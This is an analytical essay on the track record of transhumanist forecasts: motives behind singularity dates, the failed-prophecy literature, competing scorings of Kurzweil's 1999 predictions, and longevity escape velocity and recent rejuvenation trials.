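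Ćirković is more convincing when he argues that superintelligence is an empirical question, which nobody can settle by exposing an opponent's politics. He doesn't discuss dates, but the point also applies to them. Kurzweil may want 2029 to be right because he wants to live forever, but that doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Critics have interests too. Ćirković notes that Becker had a grant from a rich man's foundation.

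A forecaster's motives affect how much a listener should learn from the forecast. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035. A careful expert would predict it by then 80 percent of the time if it was coming, and 20 percent of the time if it wasn't. This expert's prediction should raise the listener's estimate to 50 percent. A hopeful believer might make the same prediction 95 percent of the time if it was coming, and 90 percent of the time if it wasn't. The believer's prediction should raise the estimate only to 21 percent. The listener has learned almost nothing, but has no reason to go below 20 percent. To show that the date is too early, a critic needs evidence about the technology.

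Forecasters who don't share the hope can also be badly wrong. Predictions in a 2008 special report on the singularity, published by the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, now look far too late. According to Geraci, most of the contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain but thought this was centuries away at the earliest.

### When the date passes

People who compare the movement to a cult sometimes add that a failed prophecy only strengthens belief. This idea comes largely from a study of a small group near Chicago. In 1954 Dorothy Martin announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter and several paid observers joined the group by posing as believers.

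*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the group had made little effort to recruit before the date. After the saucers failed to come, Martin said she had received a message that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been avoiding reporters now contacted them. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when facts contradict their beliefs. Followers who had given up too much to abandon the belief could ease the discomfort by winning converts, whose agreement would make the belief seem more plausible.

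Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that much of this account was false. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin's follower Charles Laughead had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and the researchers' own notes describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to win over five visiting teenagers.

The researchers also helped cause what they reported. Martin's followers gave Riecken a special spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to appear, Riecken told Laughead he was struggling with doubt, then came back into the house and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

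The group soon broke up. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and she didn't defend the prediction in any of the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

Other groups have fared no better. *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2023) found that the most common outcome in the published cases was that the group ended. Two influential reviews, by the religion scholars Gordon Melton and Lorne Dawson, had concluded that groups usually survive, but surviving groups are easier to find and study. Of Melton's five examples, Kelly found that two had broken up at once and a third had lost many of its members. He couldn't verify what had happened to a fourth.

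The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly had paid too little attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after 1954. He also thought that flaws in one study weakened the theory of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly supposed. Gulyas's and Kelly's accounts are compatible, because people can drop a date and keep the belief behind it. Yudkowsky, for example, gave up his early dates but still expected superintelligence. He had a better reason than Martin to keep his belief, because computers were becoming more capable.

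Kelly also found that groups last longer when they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on a leader's private revelations. Kurzweil's price curves have a similar advantage because anyone can check them. If a predicted date proves wrong, a believer can conclude that someone misread the curve and still trust the curve.

*Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on *LessWrong*, points out that Yudkowsky relied on Festinger's study in his essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. He argued that doubters leave first after a failed prediction, so the average conviction of the remaining members rises. If six members are 90 percent sure of a belief and four are 40 percent sure, the average is 70 percent. If the four leave, the average rises to 90 percent, although nobody has grown more certain. This can happen whether or not Festinger's account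 is true, so testing whether failure strengthens belief requires following the same people over time.

### Expecting what they fear

Many people who dread the singularity date it early, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people dated it early because they wanted it. Vinge expected it within decades and thought it would end the human era, and *AI 2027* presents its scenario as a warning.

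In his 1999 plan, Yudkowsky expected the nanotechnology he feared to arrive ten years before the AI he hoped for. Wishful thinking alone would have put the AI first. But the order he predicted was useful for recruiting, because it gave people a reason to support his AI project immediately. His forecast is therefore evidence against the idea that early dates are a comfort, though it is consistent with the idea that they attract support.

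Scholars who favour the religious reading can reply that fear belongs to the apocalyptic pattern too. Ruby Thelot, in the Social Science Research Council's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), compares fears of superintelligence to the coming of Gog and Magog, the final ordeal before redemption in Jewish prophecy. Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* finds an old religious split between people wary of the promised climax and people impatient for it. The religious reading is a fair description of the stories people tell, but if both hope and dread fit it, no attitude to the singularity could count against it. It also can't explain why anyone chose a particular date.

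Climate scientists also warn of disaster. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay comparing their warnings with those of evangelical Christians and AI researchers, suggests that religious narratives may have led the philosopher Toby Ord to overstate the danger of AI relative to climate change. But the story of climate change, in which human wrongdoing leads to catastrophe, fits the religious pattern at least as well as the story of AI does. Climate warnings are credible because measurements support them, regardless of the story people tell about them.

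Hope may still have influenced forecasters who are now afraid. Some of them first accepted an early date while looking forward to the singularity, and could have kept it after changing their minds about the outcome. Yudkowsky was already worried about AI when he made his confident forecast of October 2001, but he still hoped to make the first superintelligence friendly, so we can't cleanly separate hope from fear in his case.

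### Telling hope from forecasting

How people revise their dates is better evidence of whether the dates express hope than the mood of their writing. Someone who always says "twenty years" moves the date back one year every year, regardless of research results. Someone who follows the evidence moves it irregularly and in both directions. A hopeful person may move the date closer after good news but find reasons to ignore bad news.

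Moravec does well on this test. His revisions moved the arrival of brain-scale computing from his thirties to his eighties. Yudkowsky moved his date earlier, partly because of a design he hadn't tested. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 through slow and fast periods in AI, so it is unclear whether any evidence would have changed his mind.

Comparing the dates people give in public with the ones they use in private would help show whether they choose the public dates to attract support. A company founder has a reason to give investors an early year, but would plan their own retirement savings around that year only if they believed it. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is some evidence that he believes his prediction, although the stake was small for a successful inventor.

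Comfort and fundraising should also produce different patterns of dates. People looking for comfort should choose a year they can expect to live to see, as the Maes-Garreau law claims, so older people should choose earlier years. People raising money should choose a date close enough to interest a funder, whatever their own age, and keep postponing it as time passes. Kurzweil's date of 2029, the year he will turn 81, fits the first pattern, but so would a date that a forecaster had worked out honestly and seen no reason to change.

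## What the scorings of Kurzweil's predictions show

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in short, flat, present-tense statements about computers, schools, war, art and medicine. The first two dates have passed, and several people have graded his predictions for those years. Their scores range from 7 to 94 percent.

The graders mostly agree about which devices people owned in 2009, but disagree about what Kurzweil's sentences meant, how many predictions each contained, and how late a prediction could come true and still count.

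### The scores

Kurzweil was the first to grade his predictions. In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, an admirer who wrote the blog *Accelerating Future*, listed seven predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven of his 108 predictions. He said 89 were entirely correct and another 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, calculated in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) that these two groups made up 94.4 percent of the total.

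By October, Kurzweil (2010) had raised his count of the same book's predictions for 2009 to 147 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He marked 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, so he rated 86 percent correct or essentially correct. His score for the same book and deadline had fallen eight points in nine months, because the total grew by 39 predictions but the top two groups grew by only 25.

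Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted graders with less at stake. He divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on *LessWrong* and Reddit. Eighteen people signed up, and nine graded at least some of the statements, in random order, on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". In the methods post of *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong allowed two extra years, to 2011, and asked the volunteers to consider whether someone in 1999 could have profited from believing each statement. They were not to give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt or penalize obvious predictions.

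They made 531 judgements, about three per statement. In 2013 Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent "false" or "weakly false". One volunteer graded all 172 statements, almost a third of the judgements, but giving each grader equal weight hardly changed the results. A second group, from a site called Youtopia that awarded points for volunteering, was harsher, with 30 percent true and 57 percent false. These volunteers chose which statements to grade and had not been told to judge each one separately from its neighbours, and either difference could have lowered the score.

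In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results: 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. (Rounding takes the total to 101.) *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* says that there was no grace period this time, so a statement had to be true in 2019, and that graders were to ignore the effects of COVID-19. The stricter deadline may explain part of the drop from 42 to 24 percent in statements judged true or weakly true, but two more years would hardly have made the list accurate, because half the verdicts were "false".

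The lowest score, 7 percent correct, came from the software engineer Dan Luu in 2022. He graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions because a popular article had cited it in support of the 86 percent figure. He left out statements too ambiguous to grade and counted near misses as wrong.

| Grader | Statements | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 about 2009 | Correct, or likely to be within a few years | 94% |
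| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 about 2009 | Same | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171 about 2009 | Same | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | True or weakly true in 2019 | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list | True as written | 7% |

Luu also thought that people were misreading the 2020 results, because the 12 percent marked "true" is a share of the votes, not of the predictions. When he averaged the votes for each statement, only 3 of the 105 came out closer to "true" than to "weakly true". He was right about the misreading, but averaging also reduces the number of clear failures. Only 32 statements, or 30 percent, came out as "false", although 52 percent of the votes were "false". A small minority of graders can move a statement's average towards the middle from either end. For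 example, if 29 graders say "true" and five say "false", the average is no longer "true".

### Three predictions and their verdicts

Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves, computers inside hearing aids, and a brand of jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He argued, reasonably, that a phone or a music player is a personal computer even if shops don't sell it as one, but a computer in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket. Rennie found the prediction doubtful even under very loose definitions of "computer" and "jewelry". He noted that nobody would have disagreed with the first half of Kurzweil's sentence alone, which said that personal computers would come in many sizes and shapes.

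The next prediction was that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked in a network. Kurzweil marked it essentially correct. He imagined someone at a desk with a phone, camera, music player, headset, computer and printer, and added that counting each core of a multicore processor would soon bring the total past twelve. Rennie asked how many of these devices were networked with each other, beyond a phone and its earpiece. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a multicore processor is still one computer.

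He also expected people to use translating telephones "commonly". In his defence, he said that no such product was on sale in June 2009 but that phone apps had appeared by December, and he conceded that one could argue about how common they were. Rennie thought this defence was legalistic. In one of the book's imaginary conversations, a woman speaking from 2009 complains that translating telephones are "constantly screwing up", but she uses one to talk to her fiancé's father in Belgium. Kurzweil seems to have pictured an unreliable but ordinary household tool, whereas the apps available in 2009 were a novelty a few months old.

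### What moves the number

Some of Kurzweil's predictions contain several claims, and a grader has to decide whether to score them separately. For example, he predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true. But local roads were bound to stay conventional if nobody had built any intelligent roads, so the failure of Kurzweil's main claim made the second one true and earned him half marks.

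Splitting a prediction into separate claims can also count against him. For 2019 he predicted booths that would convincingly simulate touch all over the body. They would be popular for medical examinations and sex, and people would often prefer them to meeting in person. No such booths existed, so he was marked wrong several times for the same missing invention.

Partial credit affects the score even more. Before he recruited anyone, Armstrong graded ten random statements himself and found five at least partly true. Another reader regraded the same ten, required every part to be right, and put the score at 10 to 20 percent. If ten statements were each half true and half false, a strict grader would score them at 0 percent, one who gave half credit would score them at 50, and one who accepted "weakly true" could score them at 100.

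Kurzweil often counted a technology as common when it had barely reached the market. He predicted that three-dimensional chips would be commonly used, and in his reply to Anissimov he wrote that "many if not most" chips were already three-dimensional. By October he had narrowed the claim to most chips made for image sensors and for tiny mechanical devices. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey's forecast that three-dimensional devices would make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and only about 6 percent of the rest of the chip market.

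Kurzweil had a better argument about displays that project images onto the eye, since he had predicted only that they would exist. But researchers at the University of Washington had built one in the early 1990s, so on that reading the prediction was true before he made it. Rennie found the same problem in a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings. Taken literally, this was wrong. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would take over much of the work of computers, they were already doing so when he spoke.

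Graders also have to decide how much lateness to forgive. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations a second) by 2009. He described the prediction as off by a few years, while a critic called it "wildly, laughably wrong". The fastest machine at the end of 2009 had a peak speed of about 2.3 petaflops, roughly a ninth of what he predicted, and IBM's Sequoia reached a peak of 20 in 2012. Both descriptions fit because computers were improving exponentially, so the ninefold shortfall lasted only about three years.

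Kurzweil argues that his critics expect his predictions to be wrong by decades or centuries, so an error of a few years shouldn't matter. His example is a film he made, in which an AI fails the Turing test in 2029, losing him his bet with Kapor, and passes in 2033. He asks whose vision of the future would then have been correct. If the dispute is over whether machines can pass at all, his would have been. But his prediction would still have been four years early, and he had taken up forecasting to get timing right. Rennie pointed out that anyone who had launched a speech-translation product in the 1990s because of Kurzweil's forecasts could have been in trouble.

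None of these scores accounts for how hard each prediction was to make. The 2020 volunteers gave their highest rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second highest went to one that was much more impressive for 1999, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major political issue because databases would record almost everything they did. Nobody knows what score chance would produce for statements like these, though Armstrong thought even 30 percent was well above it. A commenter suggested asking non-experts in advance which of a futurist's predictions they agree with and comparing the results later. Another remembered doing nearly that as a high-school student, marking agreement and disagreement in the margins of Kurzweil's book when it came out. A few hundred copies marked this way would show whether Kurzweil predicted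 more accurately than his readers.

Armstrong's 42 percent is the most useful figure for 2009 because the volunteers followed written rules and were not grading their own predictions. Luu's 7 percent is a reasonable figure for the narrower question of how often Kurzweil was right exactly as written, but it comes from a different list of predictions. Kurzweil's own 86 percent depends on so many generous readings that it is better evidence of how he judges himself than of his accuracy.

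Kurzweil attached no probabilities to these statements, so nobody can test his calibration directly. But in another of the book's imaginary conversations, he calls his predictions for 2009 "fairly conservative, actually", so he presumably expected most of them to come true. Fewer than half the volunteers' verdicts were in his favour, even with two extra years, which makes a good case that he was overconfident.

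### The 2019 statements in 2026

The misses also tend to be too optimistic. The economist Arnold Kling reread the book about twenty years after Kurzweil wrote it. In *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, he could think of many things that had arrived later or turned out worse than Kurzweil predicted, and few that had arrived sooner or turned out better.

If a forecaster's only error is being early, more of their predictions should come true as time passes. If Kurzweil was right about what would happen but expected it ten years too soon, nearly all the predictions he made in 1999 about 2019 should be true by 2029. If he expected change to happen twice as fast as it does, they should be true by 2039, forty years after he made them instead of twenty.

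The published scores offer a place to start. All the volunteers who graded them agreed that five statements were false:

- phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images that appear through displays worn on the eyes;
- people can't always tell whether someone is physically present or a projection;
- a fully convincing simulation of touch is widely available;
- it is popular for medical examinations and sex;
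- people often prefer it even when the other person is nearby.

All five predictions are still false in 2026. Some headsets can show a caller's likeness in three dimensions, but few people own one, and nobody sells a convincing simulation of touch for the whole body. These five are a poor guide to the other hundred predictions, because they all concern virtual reality and were the ones the graders judged most clearly false.

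The next ten statements come from elsewhere in the same chapter. Four are about what computers can do, three about how widely people use them, and three about medicine. Each was false or at best doubtful in 2019.

| Statement about 2019 | Kind | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 buys the computing power of a brain | Computing | Partly true |
| Carbon-nanotube circuits are prevalent | Computing | False |
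| People talk to computers as they would to a human assistant | Computing | True |
| Many reports of computers passing the Turing test, but in tests that experts consider too easy | Computing | True |
| Keyboards are rare | Adoption | False |
| Most learning comes from simulated teachers | Adoption | False |
| Household robots are ubiquitous and reliable | Adoption | False |
| Life expectancy is over 100 | Medicine | False |
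| Paraplegic people routinely walk with robotic aids | Medicine | False |
| Watches and clothing that diagnose illness are widely used | Medicine | Partly true |

Two of the ten statements have come true, two are partly true and six are still false, though a different selection of ten would give a different total. The two clear successes are both about AI software, and both came true about five or six years late. Anyone with a phone can now hold a long spoken conversation with an AI model and show it things through the camera. The statement about the Turing test describes the present state of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor very well.

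A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* had noticed the same pattern by 2020. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had only recently become good enough to match Kurzweil's predictions, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 by extending the methods of the time. Kurzweil's errors seemed to come mostly from expecting too much change in hardware and biology. This is surprising, since his method was to extrapolate the price of hardware and assume that software would follow.

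The first row of the table shows how much depends on what a grader counts as a calculation. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* compares Kurzweil's figure for the brain, 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, with a desktop chip that cost about $4,000 in 2023 and did about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, nearly 700 times too few. But Kurzweil meant 1999 dollars, which makes the budget nearly $8,000 today, and graphics cards give more computing for the money. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025 launched at $1,999 and does about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, or up to 3.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> in the much coarser arithmetic that AI models can use. At that price, a computer with three of these cards would fit the budget. It would reach about 1.5 percent of Kurzweil's figure in 32-bit arithmetic and about half of it in the coarser arithmetic.

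Kurzweil's predictions about adoption have been much less accurate, even where the technology now works. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) noted that the nearest thing to a conversation with a simulated person at the time was a video-game character that offered a choice of about five replies. Today an AI model can explain algebra aloud for as long as a student wants, but most children still learn it from a teacher in a classroom. For the predictions to be just ten years late, keyboards would have to disappear within three years.

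Kurzweil's prediction that most meetings wouldn't require people to be in the same place shows that the available technology alone is a poor guide to adoption. Video calls had worked well enough for years, but most offices kept meeting in person until the pandemic forced them to change within weeks in 2020. Armstrong had told his graders to disregard the pandemic, which was fair, because Kurzweil couldn't have predicted its timing from his trends.

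Kurzweil's medical predictions have a mixed record at best. Watches can now warn their owners of an irregular heartbeat or signs of high blood pressure, though a doctor still has to make the diagnosis. American life expectancy was 78.9 years when *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* compared it with his prediction of over 100, and it is still about 79. On this evidence, no single correction would fix his dates, since adding six years works for some of the software predictions but even twenty wouldn't be enough for life expectancy.

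### One man's record

Kurzweil is the transhumanist graded most heavily because he made so many dated predictions, and Armstrong thanked him for having the courage to do so. Vinge and Drexler said much less in public about timing. A forecaster who published two dates, or none, can't be given a meaningful accuracy percentage, so a judgment of the movement based on Kurzweil's scores relies on its most prolific forecaster.

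His lists also cover different subjects from the movement's main hopes. Most of the 105 statements about 2019 concern everyday life, such as displays, phone calls, schools and entertainment, and many depend on his belief that people would soon wear computer screens over their eyes. A transhumanist who cared only about ageing or superintelligence needn't have shared that belief. Someone could also have rejected his law of accelerating returns, as Modis did, and still expected human-level AI this century.

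Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast of the singularity was far bolder than anything Kurzweil predicted for the same years, while Bostrom was more cautious than Kurzweil. Scoring the movement as a whole would require collecting predictions from many members, selected by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out, and grading them all the same way.

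## Predictions about medicine, ageing and nanotechnology

Kurzweil's forecast that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019 was one of his worst, and other transhumanists have also struggled to predict medicine. In early 1988, the magazine *Cryonics* published "The Future of Medicine", an unusually detailed forecast of medicine in 2008 by two cryonicists, Mike Darwin and Steve Harris. Darwin had worked in clinical medicine for most of a decade and expected slow progress, because the public and its regulators forgive few mistakes. He compared medicine to spaceflight, which would be far cheaper if people accepted astronauts dying as often as test pilots.

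### The medicine of 2008

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons do more operations through small cuts, using cameras | By 2008 | True by the mid-1990s |
| Heart disease declines gradually but still kills many people | Late 1990s and after | True |
| Health care takes more of the American economy (11 percent in 1988) | By 2008 | True, about 16 percent |
| Drugs designed to block the enzymes of viruses | By 2008 | True from 1995, for HIV |
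| Many powerful new antibiotics | By 2008 | False |
| Antibodies that carry poisons to cancer cells | Early to mid-1990s | First approval in 2000 |
| Truly effective drugs for severe obesity | Late 1980s | About 2021 |
| Animal tissue transplants are "not uncommon" | Mid- to late 1990s | Still experimental |
| Synthetic blood in frequent use | Late 1990s to early 2000s | Not yet |
| Drugs that rejuvenate the brain | Early 2000s | Not yet |

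Darwin and Harris did best on costs and on gradual improvements to existing treatments. They were partly right about diagnosis, though the genetic tests on sale in 2008 predicted most common diseases poorly. The other developments they forecast were between about five and more than thirty years late. They even got the direction of change wrong on resuscitation, Darwin's own specialty. They thought doctors might tell bystanders to stop attempting CPR, but in 2008 the American Heart Association was urging untrained bystanders to start chest compressions.

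Darwin later recalled that as he wrote, he thought almost none of what he was predicting would happen within 20 years, at least in America, but that he had to come up with something. If he remembered correctly, he published earlier dates than he believed.

The longevity site Fight Aging! argued in *Overestimating the Near Future* that laboratories had at least partly demonstrated many of these treatments, but regulation had kept them from patients. Darwin agreed in a comment there in December 2011. His team had announced in 1999 that it could revive dogs after more than 16 minutes of cardiac arrest without brain damage, but he could find no drug on sale that protected human patients in the same way.

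Regulation is only part of the explanation. AstraZeneca tested NXY-059, a close chemical relative of one of the molecules Darwin's team had used, in stroke patients. The drug looked promising in a first large trial but didn't help in a second, with more than 3,000 patients, so faster approval would only have put an ineffective drug on the market sooner.

### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Many transhumanists hope medicine will advance fast enough to keep them alive until the next advance. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a person who was 30 in 1986. He thought the medicine of 2010, 2020 and 2030 would probably extend that person's life into the 2040s or 2050s, by which time doctors might be able to reverse ageing.

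Aubrey de Grey, a biomedical gerontologist, popularised this idea as longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than one year to remaining life expectancy each year. He had close links to the singularitarians and describes himself as an adviser to the Singularity Institute in *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (de Grey, 2007).

Take a woman of 60 who can expect to live 25 more years. By 70 she has used up ten of them. If medicine adds three months a year, she gets two and a half years back and has 17.5 left. At twelve months a year she still has 25, and at 15 months she has 27.5. (This ignores a small bonus, since anyone who reaches 70 has already escaped the risks of their sixties.)

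Recorded gains in life expectancy are far below the twelve months a year needed for escape velocity. *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* (Steele, 2026) puts the current trend at a couple of months a year. *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports on a study of 23 rich countries, which found that life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. The forecast for people born between 1939 and 2000 is only two and a half to three and a half months. Even the faster rate was less than half of escape velocity, and much of it came from preventing deaths in early childhood, which does not extend the life of a 60-year-old.

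*Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) defined the threshold in terms of death rates. At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying rises by about 10 percent with each year of age. If medicine cut the death rate at every age by 10 percent a year, a person's risk of dying would stay roughly constant as they aged. The table starts with a 70-year-old who has a 2 percent chance of dying within a year.

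| Yearly fall in death rates | Risk at 70 | Risk at 80 | Risk at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5.2% | 13.5% |
| 2 percent | 2% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| 10 percent | 2% | 1.8% | 1.6% |

De Grey complained that the economists whose book he was reviewing had not considered a fall of more than 2 percent a year. He thought medicine could achieve a much faster fall by repairing the damage that builds up in ageing bodies, which he sorted into seven kinds. If the first repairs added 30 percent to healthy life, scientists would have about 20 more years to develop better treatments for the people who received them.

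The second treatment has to be better than the first. In Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, de Grey explains that repeating the same therapy would do less good each time, and ageing would soon outpace it. He expects improvements to come quickly after the first success, as they did in aviation. But rapid improvement can end, as it did for the speed of airliners, which are slower today than Concorde was in 1976. If the second treatment took 30 years instead of 20, many of the first patients would die waiting for it.

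### De Grey's dates and Kurzweil's

In 2004, de Grey wrote that effective rejuvenation therapies for people were probably at least 25 years away and could take 100. He later estimated when there would be an even chance of reaching escape velocity. In Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, he said 20 to 25 years but called the timeframe "extraordinarily speculative". Fight Aging!'s *Reporting on the Longevity Leaders Conference*, which covers a meeting held in about 2019, says he had shortened his estimate from 20 years to 18. In 2021, he gave a 50 percent chance within 15 years, according to the SENS Research Foundation's *Defeating Aging by 2036*. Hopewell's *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (2026) says he now gives about even odds by the mid-to-late 2030s.

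De Grey's predicted date has stayed at about 2036 or 2037 instead of moving back as time passes, and he has admitted to far more doubt than Yudkowsky did in 2001. His best-known claim, quoted in National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026), sounds much more confident. He says that the first person to live to 1,000 "is probably already alive today". This follows from his arithmetic if escape velocity arrives within a few decades, because some of today's children would still be young enough to benefit from every later improvement.

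De Grey also set a milestone that is easier to check. He wanted scientists to triple the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan. A mouse that would normally die at three would start treatment at two and live to five. In 2004 he thought there was a high probability of this happening within ten years, given perhaps $100 million a year of focused funding, but more than twenty years later nobody has done it.

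Aubrey de Grey's defence is that he never got the money. In Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on Progress and Timescales in Rejuvenation Research* (2018), he said that $50 million a year would let his foundation work about three times faster. But ageing research is no longer short of money. Altos Labs alone started in 2022 with $3 billion, enough for 30 years of the programme he described in 2004. Altos has spent its money on a different approach, so this isn't a fair test of his plan. Still, if money had been the main obstacle to controlling ageing, this much funding should have brought his predicted date forward, and it has barely moved.

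Kurzweil expects escape velocity sooner. He told *Playboy* in 2016 that it would come around 2029. In his 2024 book he wrote that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach it by around 2030, and in interviews this year he has said 2032. His date has slipped by three years over the past decade, while his date for human-level AI has stayed the same. Hopewell notes that the geneticist George Church, another optimist, has suggested 2050.

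Kurzweil's wording will make the forecast hard to score. Nobody can observe a living person's remaining life expectancy, so statisticians estimate it from deaths. If a few thousand unusually careful people reached escape velocity in 2032, their death rates would take years to show it. If the whole population did, the death rate among 80-year-olds would start to fall by about a tenth every year, which would be a clear sign.

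### What past gains can't settle

In 2024 the demographer Jay Olshansky and his colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, using data from the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on Lifespan.io, they defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per year, less than a third of escape velocity. They found that gains had slowed markedly since 1990. On average, 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born today in these places are expected to reach 100.

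They also calculated that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require death rates to fall by 9.5 percent, and that raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a fall of 20.3 percent. De Grey's escape velocity would require death rates to fall by about 9.5 percent every year.

De Grey accepted the data but called the title "appalling", because the paper gave no reason to think that breakthroughs against ageing were implausible. William Mair, a biologist who studies ageing, made the same point in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024). Nobody used a treatment designed to slow ageing during the years the study covers, so its data can't show whether such a treatment would work. Blagosklonny adds in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (2021) that diets, drugs and genetic changes have all extended maximum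 lifespan in animals.

Olshansky is more careful in his text than in his title. He writes that radical life extension is implausible "unless the process of biological aging can be slowed", and describes today's limits as "not brick walls". The two sides therefore agree that ordinary medicine will not allow anyone to reach longevity escape velocity. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Will we ever achieve immortality?* that life expectancy has roughly doubled in 150 years, but nobody has lived past 120 since Jeanne Calment died at 122 in 1997.

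This leaves de Grey's and Kurzweil's dates with very little support. The reply to Olshansky is that something new could break the trend, but a forecaster can't use the trend to predict when that would happen. Steven Austad, a biologist who has bet Olshansky that someone alive in 2000 will reach 150, says that winning would take a breakthrough, probably by the middle of this century, which is well after 2032.

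### Younger cells in mice and people

The most promising new approach is partial reprogramming. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that help control which genes are active, and the pattern of marks changes with age. Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Researchers now switch on three of the four for a limited time, leaving out one that can cause cancer, in the hope of making the cell younger without changing its type.

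The geneticist David Sinclair's team tried cell reprogramming in mice in 2020. *全球首例人体内细胞重编程抗衰老疗法开始临床试验，治疗青光眼* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that twice as many of the nerve cells linking the eye to the brain survived, five times as many regrew, and the animals' sight recovered.

*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* notes that reprogramming can also extend life in old animals. In a 2024 experiment by Rejuvenate Bio, mice treated at 124 weeks old lived about another 18 weeks, while untreated mice lived another nine. The treatment doubled their remaining lifespan but added only about two months, because it began so late in life.

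In April 2026 a man with advanced glaucoma became the first person to receive ER-100, a reprogramming therapy that Sinclair helped invent. A doctor injects a virus carrying the three genes into one eye, and the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline for eight weeks to switch the genes on. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体* (2026) reports on the first three patients, who received the lowest dose. After 56 days, two could see better at some points in their field of vision, and none had suffered a serious side effect.

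The headline of Park's *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (2026) is rightly tentative, because scores on visual field tests vary from day to day and often improve with practice, and two patients are too few to rule out either explanation. The trial's first phase, which could last five years, is meant only to show that ER-100 is safe. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing at the University of Washington, sees enormous potential in reprogramming but fears catastrophic side effects. If the genes stay slightly active, cells could turn back into stem cells and form tumours.

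The company Insilico used AI to discover a lung drug called rentosertib. Six "ageing clocks", programs that estimate biological age from proteins in the blood, all gave younger readings for patients who took it, by up to six years. But Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, explains that these patients were ill, so the drug may have changed their proteins by treating the disease without slowing ageing. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told Negrin Ochoa (2026), for the Wall Street Journal's *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes*, that proving an effect on ageing would take a decade. He called the idea that AI will soon double lifespans "absolute nonsense".

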